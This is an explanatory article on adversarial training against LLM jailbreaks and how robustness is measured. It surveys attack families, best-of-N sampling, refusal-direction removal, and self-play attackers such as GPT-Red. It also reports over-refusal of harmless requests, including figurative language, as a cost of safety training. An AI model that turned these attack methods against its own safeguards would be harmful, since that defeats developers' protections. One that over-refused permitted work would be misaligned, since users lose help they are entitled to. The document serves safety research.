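# Adversarial training against jailbreaks, and whether its protection survives public attack

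## Jailbreaks, refusal training and how robustness is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn enough chemistry, biology and computer security to help with dangerous tasks, so developers train them to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model or its safeguards to allow what the developer meant to block. One response is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for attacks against the model and trains it on the ones found so that it learns to withstand them. How much protection this provides, and how long it lasts once the model is public, is still disputed.

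Developers repeatedly report that almost no attack succeeds and release the model, and within days someone announces a jailbreak. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a spokesperson said it had undergone about 5,000 hours of red teaming beforehand, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers nonetheless claimed to have jailbroken it. The developer and the researchers can both be right, because "the attack succeeded" can refer to one try or to the best of a thousand, and to the model alone or to the model with all its filters switched on.

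### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Developers then train it further on conversations, rewarding useful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. Rewarding these refusals is called refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, says the company's training for biology used a mixture of real user conversations and synthetic ones, built around threat scenarios that cover a range of dangerous agents and laboratory workflows. (A system card is the report a developer publishes at release on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.)

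Refusal training makes refusals more likely rather than installing a fixed rule, and it works most reliably on requests that resemble the training examples. Too much of it causes over-refusal, where the model also turns away harmless requests. The GPT-5.6 figures show this tradeoff. On OpenAI's test of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the family, avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time, slightly down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. On benign biology requests, it avoided over-refusing 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%. A robustness figure means little without the matching over-refusal figure, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect robustness score.

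### Families of attack

Most jailbreaks belong to a handful of families. Role-play and framing add a story, a claimed profession or a justification, so that the request no longer looks like those the model learned to refuse. Encoding puts the request into a cipher, an odd format or a language that safety training barely covered. Optimised strings are pieces of text, often gibberish to a human reader, that a program has searched for because they raise the chance of compliance. Many-turn escalation starts with innocent questions and works toward the real request over a long conversation. Repeated sampling sends the same request many times, since chat models pick their words partly at random and may comply on a later attempt.

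Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though the two are often grouped together. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. The outsider typically hides hostile instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing a task. Prompt injection also causes different damage, such as leaked private data, deleted files and unauthorised emails.

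Failure rates for prompt injection do not carry over to jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% against direct attacks and 3.77% against attacks arriving through tools and outside content, all written by an automated attacker that OpenAI trained. These results are weak evidence of whether a determined user can extract a dangerous protocol, although OpenAI's "direct" category, in which a user tries to override the instructions of whoever set up the chatbot, is close to jailbreaking.

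### What an attack success rate counts

The standard measure of robustness is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies report it as the share of harmful requests for which the attack eventually got a harmful answer, however many attempts that took. OpenAI's prompt-injection figures instead give the share of attempts that succeeded.

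This matters more than it sounds. Chouldechova and colleagues take apart a published comparison in which a new jailbreak scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method had drawn 392 answers to each request and counted a success if the best of them was harmful. The older method got one answer per request. A request with a mere 1% chance of success per attempt would fall about 98% of the time over 392 attempts, so the comparison could not show that the new method was better. In an experiment of their own they sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak at all, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Fifty tries each, at a high randomness setting, produced at least one "success" on 83% of the requests. The best dedicated jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88%. (They also found that many of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as a question about using dating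 apps, so the 83% is hardly a measure of danger.)

A program called the judge usually decides whether an answer counts as harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three small models and scored the answers in several ways. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a judge checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed were just the request translated back into English.

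A judge can also be wrong by different amounts for different models. If the true success rate is α, the judge correctly flags a fraction TPR of harmful answers, and it wrongly flags a fraction FPR of harmless ones, then the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. A buyer comparing these rates would conclude that one system was clearly safer.

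The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the choice of judge. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that existed before the defence did, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues adaptively attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and for most, the success rate rose above 90%. For two defences against prompt injection, the rate rose from as low as 1% under a benchmark's static attacks to above 95%. The researchers deliberately used a great deal of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, and they did not try to measure how hard that was.

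The difficulty of an attack also depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can compute directly how each change to a prompt shifts the answer. Without the weights, the attacker can only send prompts and read the responses, which sometimes include the model's word probabilities. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which makes jailbreaking almost unnecessary. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the developer can no longer patch the downloaded copies.

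A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, compares it to a recipe, as opposed to a one-off in which the model says something toxic. Developers worry about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many steps, and most attackers will give up if they need a new jailbreak for each step.

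Davies also explains the opening puzzle most directly. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, and about ten minutes on other harmful categories. The system card can therefore report strong protection in the first area while people post screenshots of jailbreaks from the second. Davies himself says time-to-break is a crude measure, but the gap is too wide to depend on the details of how it was measured.

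### A thousand attempts at one in a thousand

Suppose each attempt at a given request succeeds with probability 0.1%, and attempts are independent. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If each jailbreak attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 0.1%, a developer who tries each request once will correctly measure a 0.1% success rate, but an attacker who automates 1,000 attempts at one request has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Likewise, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers will report at least one jailbreak in 63% of thousand-answer batches, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

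Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B. In their baseline test, with one try per request, the stricter judge found no successes. When they sampled 100 answers per request, it found at least one success on half of the requests. A success rate of roughly 0.7% per attempt would be enough to produce that result, yet a single pass over 50 requests at that rate would show no successes about 70% of the time. The 50% figure is uncertain because some of the answers were incoherent or off topic and nobody had checked this judge against human graders, but the difference between one try and a hundred is still hard to dismiss.

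Real attempts are not independent, though, and the error can go either way.

It can make the formula too pessimistic. Requests differ in difficulty, and an average hides this. Say 1% of requests give way on one attempt in ten and the other 99% never do. The average is again 0.1% per attempt, but a thousand attempts at each will break only 1% of the requests, nowhere near 63%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this into a model by letting each request have its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, where α is now a shape parameter and no longer a success rate. For large N, the share of requests broken within N attempts is then approximately

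1 − C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values they use in a simulation, one attempt breaks about 9% of requests and fifty attempts break about 66%. Plugging the 9% average into the simple formula would have given 99%. The stubborn requests hold out far longer than the average suggests. On real attacks, their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points against 12.04 for a naive baseline. It also explains why attacks can swap places. One method that did worse than a rival on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

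But the formula can also be too optimistic, because attackers learn from earlier attempts. An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt has a rising chance of success, and one who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it across many requests. Banning accounts after repeated suspicious attempts helps the defender by reducing K, at least until the attacker opens a new account.

### The model and the system around it

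A commercial chatbot combines a model with safety classifiers and monitoring. The classifiers are separate models that read requests, answers or internal activations and block harmful exchanges, while monitoring can lead to a suspended account. A test of the deployed system includes all the defenses an attacker would face, so measuring the effect of training requires testing the model alone.

The main jailbreak evaluation in OpenAI's system card tests the model alone against multi-turn attacks from the company's own red teaming, and scores the worst case. A month later, *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for an updated version, still called such results "directional rather than definitive".

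The July card also reports how one universal jailbreak performed in both kinds of test. OpenAI found the jailbreak by automated search and tried it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards running, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after further fixes it solved none. That final zero is a static result, so it shows that OpenAI blocked this jailbreak but not how many others remain.

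Outsiders can confuse the two levels in the other direction, by assuming that getting past a model's refusals also defeats its separate classifiers. In June 2026 a well-known jailbreaker announced success against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic responded, in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that persuading a model to comply after it refuses is a longstanding weakness of nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers in place. Getting past the refusals counts as a jailbreak under the broad definition, but it doesn't show whether an attacker can get anything dangerous.

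### Who attacks, and when

Developers' internal teams test first, and they increasingly automate the work. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Invited experts test next. Four private firms tested the safeguards for more than a month and, unlike ordinary attackers, could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Government institutes often test before release too. The UK's AISI had similar access to GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected that more would be found.

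The last kind of test is public red teaming, in which people the developer did not select attack the model through contests, bounties or ordinary use after release. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty that it said "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", according to ITPro. After the release, Anthropic opened another programme through which security researchers can submit jailbreaks for review.

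A thousand hours is a long test, but the public can spend more time than that attacking a model. If a model has a hundred million users and one in a thousand spends six minutes trying to break it, the total is 10,000 hours. Most of those attempts will be amateurish, and few of the people will have the inside information that invited testers get. But they have no deadline, and they can copy each other.

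Researchers and developers draw three lessons from this. Some think robustness comes from training against stronger attackers, above all through self-play, in which an attacking model and defending models train together against each other, so that the finished model has already faced stronger attacks than most people will devise. Others think no amount of training can guarantee refusal, because attackers act after the defence is finished and need only one gap. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* takes the third view, that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for now. It argues that developers should rely on defence in depth, several imperfect safeguards that an attacker must defeat together, to keep jailbreaks narrow or difficult and to shut down quickly the ones that work.

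## How a model is trained against attacks

Adversarial training alternates between two jobs. A search program looks for the attack that works best against the model as it currently stands, and an update then changes the model so that it refuses anyway. The idea came from image recognition, where a classifier that labels a photo correctly can fail on a copy with changes too faint for a person to see. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form there in 2018:

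min over θ of E[ max over δ in T(x) of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y the correct output, f the model and θ its weights. The attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set T(x). The loss L grows as the model's output gets worse, and E averages over the training examples. The inner part, max, is the attacker's search for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part, min, is the developer's search for weights that keep the average loss low under those changes. In practice, the training program only approximates both searches. It takes a few attack steps, updates the weights once, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

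The repetition matters. A developer could instead collect harmful prompts once and train on that fixed set. Jain and colleagues tried this in 2023, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the results as negative. The attacks in that experiment never adjusted to the changing model.

### What text changes

This method suits images well because they have two advantages that text lacks. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can use the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) to adjust every pixel at once, and researchers can define T(x) by capping the size of the change.

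A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so an attacker can only substitute whole tokens and test the results. An attacker appending 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^90 possible strings to search. The standard program for this search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to pick promising substitutions. Training needs thousands of attacks, but Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG still took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters.

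There is also no agreed limit on what an attacker may write. A faint change to a photo doesn't change what it shows, but a jailbreak can be a long story, a cipher or a whole conversation. Anyone who trains a language model this way has to pick a set of attacks that a program can search, and hope that the robustness extends to attacks outside that set. Most of the disagreement about these methods is over how far it extends.

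The target is also less clear, because a chat model can comply with a harmful request in countless ways, whereas a photo has one right label. Researchers usually pick one harmful answer for each request and search for a prompt that makes the model likely to give that answer.

### Searching in text

Mazeika and colleagues made the search practical by continuing from earlier attacks. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each training step, the program draws eight, improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and updates the model on the results. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 500 steps, or 16 hours on a machine with eight A100s.

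The loss has three terms:

−log(1 − p(harmful answer | attack)) − log p(refusal | attack) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The first term trains the model away from the harmful answer, and the second trains it toward a fixed refusal. A model could satisfy both by refusing everything, so the third term trains it to keep answering ordinary requests well. Nearly every later method has some version of this third term, and how well the term works depends on which harmless requests it includes.

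R2D2 was effective against GCG, the attack used in its training. GCG succeeded with 5.9% of its attack prompts against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% on the 13B version, which had been the hardest models to break. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to refusals. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality scored out of ten, the R2D2 model got 6.0 and a comparable ordinary model got 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that a model can be made robust without losing much general performance.

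*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adversarially trained model refused "Tell me a story" in a chat. The harmful requests in its training were nearly all commands, so it had learned to refuse commands. It would answer the same requests, including harmful ones, when they were phrased as polite questions. Common benchmarks had missed the problem because they usually leave out the chat template, the markers that tell a model it is in a conversation, and the model behaved differently without them.

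A cheaper text search is possible if the attacks in training can be shorter than the ones the model will face. Longer strings make stronger attacks but take more memory and time to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, proved an upper bound on a trained model's error under attack that depends on the ratio

√(attack length) / (training length).

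For an attack of 100 tokens against a model trained on strings of 20 tokens, the ratio of the square root of the attack length to the training length is 10/20, or 0.5. If the attacker moves to 400 tokens, the ratio doubles to 1, and the developer can bring it back to 0.5 by training on 40 tokens. The attacker has to quadruple the attack length each time the developer doubles the training length, which favors the developer. But the law describes only this rate of growth, so it can't be used to tell whether 20 tokens are enough to begin with.

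The proof also covers a model much simpler than a chatbot, a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear step that learns linear regression from worked examples in its prompt. The "suffix" is a set of extra examples, each of which the attacker may shift by a limited amount. The proof assumes that the data follow a normal distribution and that training starts from a convenient set of weights. The evidence for real models is only experimental. On each of five open models, GCG training with 20-token strings cut the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. That supports the trend, but a 30% cut can still leave many successful attacks, and neither the theorem nor the experiments cover role-play, persuasion or any other attack that doesn't use an appended string.

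### Searching inside the model

Xhonneux and colleagues searched for attacks among embeddings instead of in text. An embedding is the long list of numbers a model looks up for each token before processing it. Because these numbers can vary continuously, gradients work as they do for images. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the program takes ten gradient steps to find the small shift to each token's embedding in a harmful request that makes the harmful answer most likely. Each shift is at most 5% to 10% of an average embedding's length. The model then trains on nearly the same three-part loss as R2D2, with a cut-off that stops the toward and away terms from pushing too far.

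One R2D2 attack takes 2,570 passes through the model, compared with 20 for a CAT attack. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a whole R2D2 training run takes 299 times as much computation as a CAT run, but they assume 2,000 steps for R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 steps and Xhonneux and colleagues' other figures unchanged, the ratio is about 75.

Most of these attacks match no text, so no user could type them, but training against them still helped models resist attacks that users can type. On Zephyr 7B, a small open model, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and on 40% after R2D2. In a control run, the same fine-tuning without the embedding attacks made a model no more robust, which supports the view that the protection came from training against those attacks. The group also tried a variant, CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations because its loss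 keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model. None of the attacks they ran against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO succeeded, though the test had only 40 requests.

Latent adversarial training applies the attack deeper inside the model, to its hidden states. These are the lists of numbers, one for every token, that each of the model's dozens of layers passes on. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed these states to draw out harmful behaviour and trained the model to resist. This also takes far less computation than searching for attacks in text. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), Coalson and Hong later ran six attacks against five models trained in various ways. Averaged over models and attacks, 2.1% of requests drew a harmful answer after latent training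 and 4.5% after CAT, compared with about 28% for the same models with only their original refusal training.

### Why embedding attacks carry over to text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theoretical account of why this works. They use the same kind of one-layer linear model as the short-string proof and add an embedding step, which multiplies each input by a matrix W. During training, the attacker shifts the embedded examples by up to ε. At test time a different attacker shifts M of the N original examples, before embedding, by up to ρ. The error under that second attack is then at most of the order of

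(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. The σ's are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so practising against larger shifts inside the model lowers the bound on errors from shifts outside it. If every singular value is 1, the fraction is proportional to 1/(1 + ε⁴). Going from ε = 0 to ε = 1 halves it, and ε = 2 divides it by 17.

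This explanation is reasonable, but the proof does not fully establish it for a chatbot. The true error does not have to fall when the bound on it falls. The singular values come from the trained model, so they can change with ε, and the formula does not show how. The proof also replaces the real training objective with a simpler upper bound and requires embeddings to have no more dimensions than the inputs.

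The formula suggests that keeping the singular values of W close together, so that none is very large or very small, would be an improvement. Fu and Wang added a term for this to CAT's loss and trained six models, with mixed results. On Llama 2 7B, the share of GCG attempts that succeeded fell from 23.6% under CAT to 15.6%, with little loss of usefulness. Vicuna 7B became much more useful than under plain CAT but slightly easier to attack. Llama 3.1 8B became a good deal less useful.

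The cause of these changes is also unclear. The new method gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in plain CAT, and that difference alone could make a model more helpful and less robust. The new term had a weight of 0.5 in these runs. Fu and Wang tried weights from 0.2 to 1.0 on two of the models and found no consistent effect, which they attribute to the optimiser.

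The reported training time for plain CAT, which updated only a small set of added weights, was about 16 minutes for the slowest of the six models. But usefulness fell sharply. Mistral 7B's answers beat those of an older reference model 91% of the time before CAT and 16% of the time after it.

### Mixing text and embedding attacks

Small shifts around a plain request miss most of the ways to reword it. *MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) therefore uses a program that first paraphrases the harmful request with stock persuasion techniques, then searches for the worst small embedding shift around the paraphrase. The permitted set becomes R(x) + B(ε), where R(x) is the set of paraphrases and B(ε) is the set of all shifts of size up to ε. Some training batches use paraphrases and others use the plain request. The loss is the same three-part one, and training takes about as long as CAT because the paraphrases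 are quick to generate.

They also proposed a stricter measure, the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeds. This reflects the threat better than an average, because an attacker who fails with one method can try another. The table gives their results for Zephyr 7B, in percent. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
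|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 5.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Latent (KL version) | 45.0 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG attacks | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on paraphrases alone protects a model against paraphrase-like attacks, while training on embedding shifts alone works better against GCG than against PAIR. Using the two separately within one run reduced the worst-case attack success rate to 22.5%, and applying one on top of the other reduced it to 15%. Adding GCG attacks to the mix halved that rate, but took eight times as much compute and made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

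Attack success rates are much higher under the stricter measure, which counts a request as broken if at least one attack succeeds. For Llama 3 8B with latent training, Coalson and Hong report an average success rate of 2.0% over six attacks. *MixAT* reports results for two versions of that model, and at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests for one and 67.5% for the other.

The individual figures are less reliable than they look in the table. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, on the same base model. In this table the rates are 7.5% and 42.5%, so the ranking is reversed. PAIR's results depend on the attacking model, random sampling and the number of attempts allowed, and different choices can apparently reverse the order of two defences. MixAT's lead on the combined measure is too large for these choices alone to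 explain, but it was measured against known attack methods, and newer attacks later broke several defences of this generation.

### Training the attacker too

All of these methods tell the search program what kind of attack to look for. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, instead trained a language model to attack by reinforcement learning, with no examples of jailbreaks to copy. (OpenAI has trained an automated attacker too, called GPT-Red.) The attacker rewrites a harmful request, the target model answers, and a judge scores the result. The attacker's reward is

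(1 − r) × (s + c)/2 × I,

where r is 1 if the target refused and 0 otherwise, s and c measure from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing the answer is, and I measures how far the answer fulfils the original request. Multiplying by I closes a loophole. An attacker could otherwise earn reward by turning the harmful request into a harmless one, which the target would happily answer.

The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, then trains on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that got past it. It receives no reward for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, with more for a refusal that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative. This form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt, so if the model complies every time, it has no better answer to learn from. After this stage, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none. The researchers then sampled many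 more answers, kept the best refusals and trained the defender on those directly. They mixed in as many harmless question-and-answer pairs as harmful ones to limit over-refusal.

StrongREJECT scores answers from 0 to 1, with zero for a refusal and higher scores for more specific and convincing harmful answers. The defender's average score on five attack methods it had never trained on fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. Two further rounds of attack and defence increased the reduction to 76%. Another experiment changed only the attacks used in training. A defender trained on PAIR's attacks did well against PAIR but reduced the score by only 28.6% overall, which suggests that the variety of the attacks mattered, and not just the extra training.

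PAIR itself, which adapts to refusals, was the hardest to defend against among the attacks that rewrite a request in English. The scores against it fell by only 20% to 28%. For requests translated into rarely used languages, the score on one of the two test sets nearly tripled, from a very low 0.040 to 0.115.

The training also made the defender refuse some kinds of harmless request. It answered all 100 ordinary harmless prompts in one test, but those came from the same collection as its harmless training data. On XSTest it answered only 44.4% of the harmless requests. It answered 96% of those about public figures and 76% of those about definitions, but only 24% of those with figurative language, 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters and 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games and stories. Its MT-Bench score dropped from 7.42 to 5.50.

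Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this drawback is the method's strength, because most jailbreaks used in practice involve some kind of pretending. They have a point, and a bank's help desk would hardly notice the drawback, though a novelist would. Refusing figures of speech is harder to defend, since a figure of speech is not a fictional scenario, and the defender seems to have learned what attacks look like more than the intent behind them. These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, so nobody yet knows how the tradeoff looks in a larger one.

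### Matching a jailbreak to the plain request

A jailbreak usually disguises a request that the model would refuse if it were stated plainly. Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to make the model treat the disguised and plain versions alike. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied it to five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

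Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a jailbreak version of it. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request, and the model in training reads the jailbreak. The two prompts have different wording, but both end with the same handful of formatting tokens, about six, that close the user's message and open the model's turn. The loss is the squared distance between the two models' hidden states at those positions, added up over every layer:

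sum over layers and positions of ‖h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain request)‖²

A second copy of this term, computed on harmless prompts, keeps the model's hidden states close to the original model's. The loss has no term for refusal, so the model is trained only to handle an attacked request as the original handled the plain one. The method can therefore help only where the original would have refused the plain request.

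Each model needed only about 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts. Training involved no search for attacks because the jailbreaks had been generated beforehand with PAIR. Unlike the min-max recipe, this method does not update the attacks as the model changes.

A model trained this way might resist only the attacks used in its training. To test this, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each finished model. They gave it 40 attempts per request and counted a request as broken if any attempt worked. On Qwen3-8B, the attacker broke every request before the defence and none after it. The share of requests broken fell from 94% to 1% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 88% to 33% on Gemma-4-E4B. A rival method uses the same pairs to train the model to reproduce the original model's written answer and reasoning. After that training, the attacker still broke 30%, 1% and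 57% of requests on the three models, respectively.

These are good results against an adaptive attack, but the attacker was a small model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on only 15 requests. By comparison, OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. The defended models also lost some general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 83.1% to 75.2% and Qwen3-8B from 80.3% to 75.0%. The same kind of adversarial training worked much less well against prompt injection. With eight tries per case, an adaptive attacker hijacked 37% of cases on the most resistant model and nearly all of them on the least resistant.

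One experiment suggests why the jailbreak defence works. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's chain of thought with one that had led the undefended model to comply. Models defended with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while models trained on written answers often followed the inserted reasoning. Activation training acts just before the reasoning starts, so the decision to refuse seems to be made by then.

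### Making refusal redundant

That decision has a surprisingly simple form. A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction in that space. To estimate it, a researcher averages the hidden states for harmful requests, averages them for harmless ones, and subtracts:

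r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

Adding r to a model's hidden states makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing their component along r makes it answer harmful ones. Shah and colleagues found a similar direction in the change that activation training makes to Qwen3-8B. Adding it to the original model produced refusals, and subtracting it from the defended model undid most of the defence.

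Later work found several refusal directions in a typical model, but Coalson and Hong showed that removing a single one was still enough to disable refusal in the four models they tested. All six jailbreaks they tried also reduced how strongly harmful requests activated that direction, by as much as 83%. These included gibberish strings, persuasion and scrambled word order, so very different jailbreaks seem to exploit the same weak point.

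Their remedy borrows the engineering idea of failing closed, as a lock does when it stays shut after part of it breaks. In each of ten training rounds, a program finds a direction in the model's hidden states whose removal disables refusal, adds it to a list, and removes every listed direction while the model reads harmful requests. The model is then trained to refuse anyway, which it can do only by basing refusal on something else. On harmless requests, the program removes nothing, and a separate loss term keeps the model's word probabilities close to the original model's.

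With this method, raising the weight on that separate term makes the model more helpful but less robust. On Gemma 2 2B, with the weight at zero, the four strongest attacks succeeded on 0.1% of requests, but the model answered only 40.8% of harmless ones. Raising the weight to 2 increased the attacks' success rate to 1.8% and the share of harmless requests answered to 94.5%.

Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, the lowest of the methods Coalson and Hong compared. Latent adversarial training averaged 2.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The models also answered more harmless requests, which was a clearer advantage, though the comparison somewhat favors this method because its training data included 200 XSTest prompts and the over-refusal test used 50 others from the same set. Despite the low average, the word-scrambling attack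 still succeeded on 21.5% of requests against Gemma 2 9B, a model on which latent adversarial training had stopped it completely.

The best evidence for redundancy comes from removing the directions again. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0% to 1%. In a version whose training had removed only the newest direction each round, the share rose to 97%. The jailbreaks still weakened the first five directions, by 10% to 58%, but none suppressed all five at once. The last five were hardly active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that by the later rounds the model was refusing through nonlinear mechanisms that their search cannot detect. If so, it would also be hard for them to check whether an attacker could disable those mechanisms.

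## The case that stronger automated attackers make stronger models

Most of the attackers in the experiments above were small programs that ran for minutes or hours. OpenAI's researchers think this is a large part of why adversarial training has disappointed, because a model learns to resist the attacks it meets in training, and those came from weak attackers. If they are right, more computing power should help a great deal, because reinforcement learning can teach a language model to attack, just as it teaches one to write software.

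Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that a model trained on a limited collection of attacks soon learns the particular patterns in it and stays vulnerable to anyone who adapts. Developers already reward models for resisting attacks by human testers, by other models prompted to attack, and by real users, but these collections of attacks are limited in size. An attacker that keeps learning would keep producing attacks the model can't yet handle.

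OpenAI had already trained an attacker this way for its web-browsing agent. The company's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) adds two arguments. First, an attacker built from a frontier model improves whenever frontier models do, so the pressure on the defence grows with the models' abilities. Second, OpenAI's own attacker can read the defender's private reasoning, which outsiders never see, giving it a head start. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of attackers rather than eliminate prompt injection, which the post calls "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

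### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained it with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest published safety training run. It used self-play, so the defending models learned at the same time.

At each step, the training program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. It also picks the one place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page, a downloaded file or the output of a tool. The attacker, GPT-Red, usually receives the user's latest message and the original content of that place, and it can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. It then submits a final attack, the program inserts it, and the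 defender continues its task.

GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack achieves its goal, and nothing if the attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider could not reach. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Without the task requirement, it could earn its reward by stopping work whenever anything looked odd. Unlike in the min-max objective, the two rewards are therefore not exact opposites, since both sides earn little if the defender ignores the attack but botches the task.

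Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that could revise its attack after each response with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that revised succeeded on more of the test cases, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

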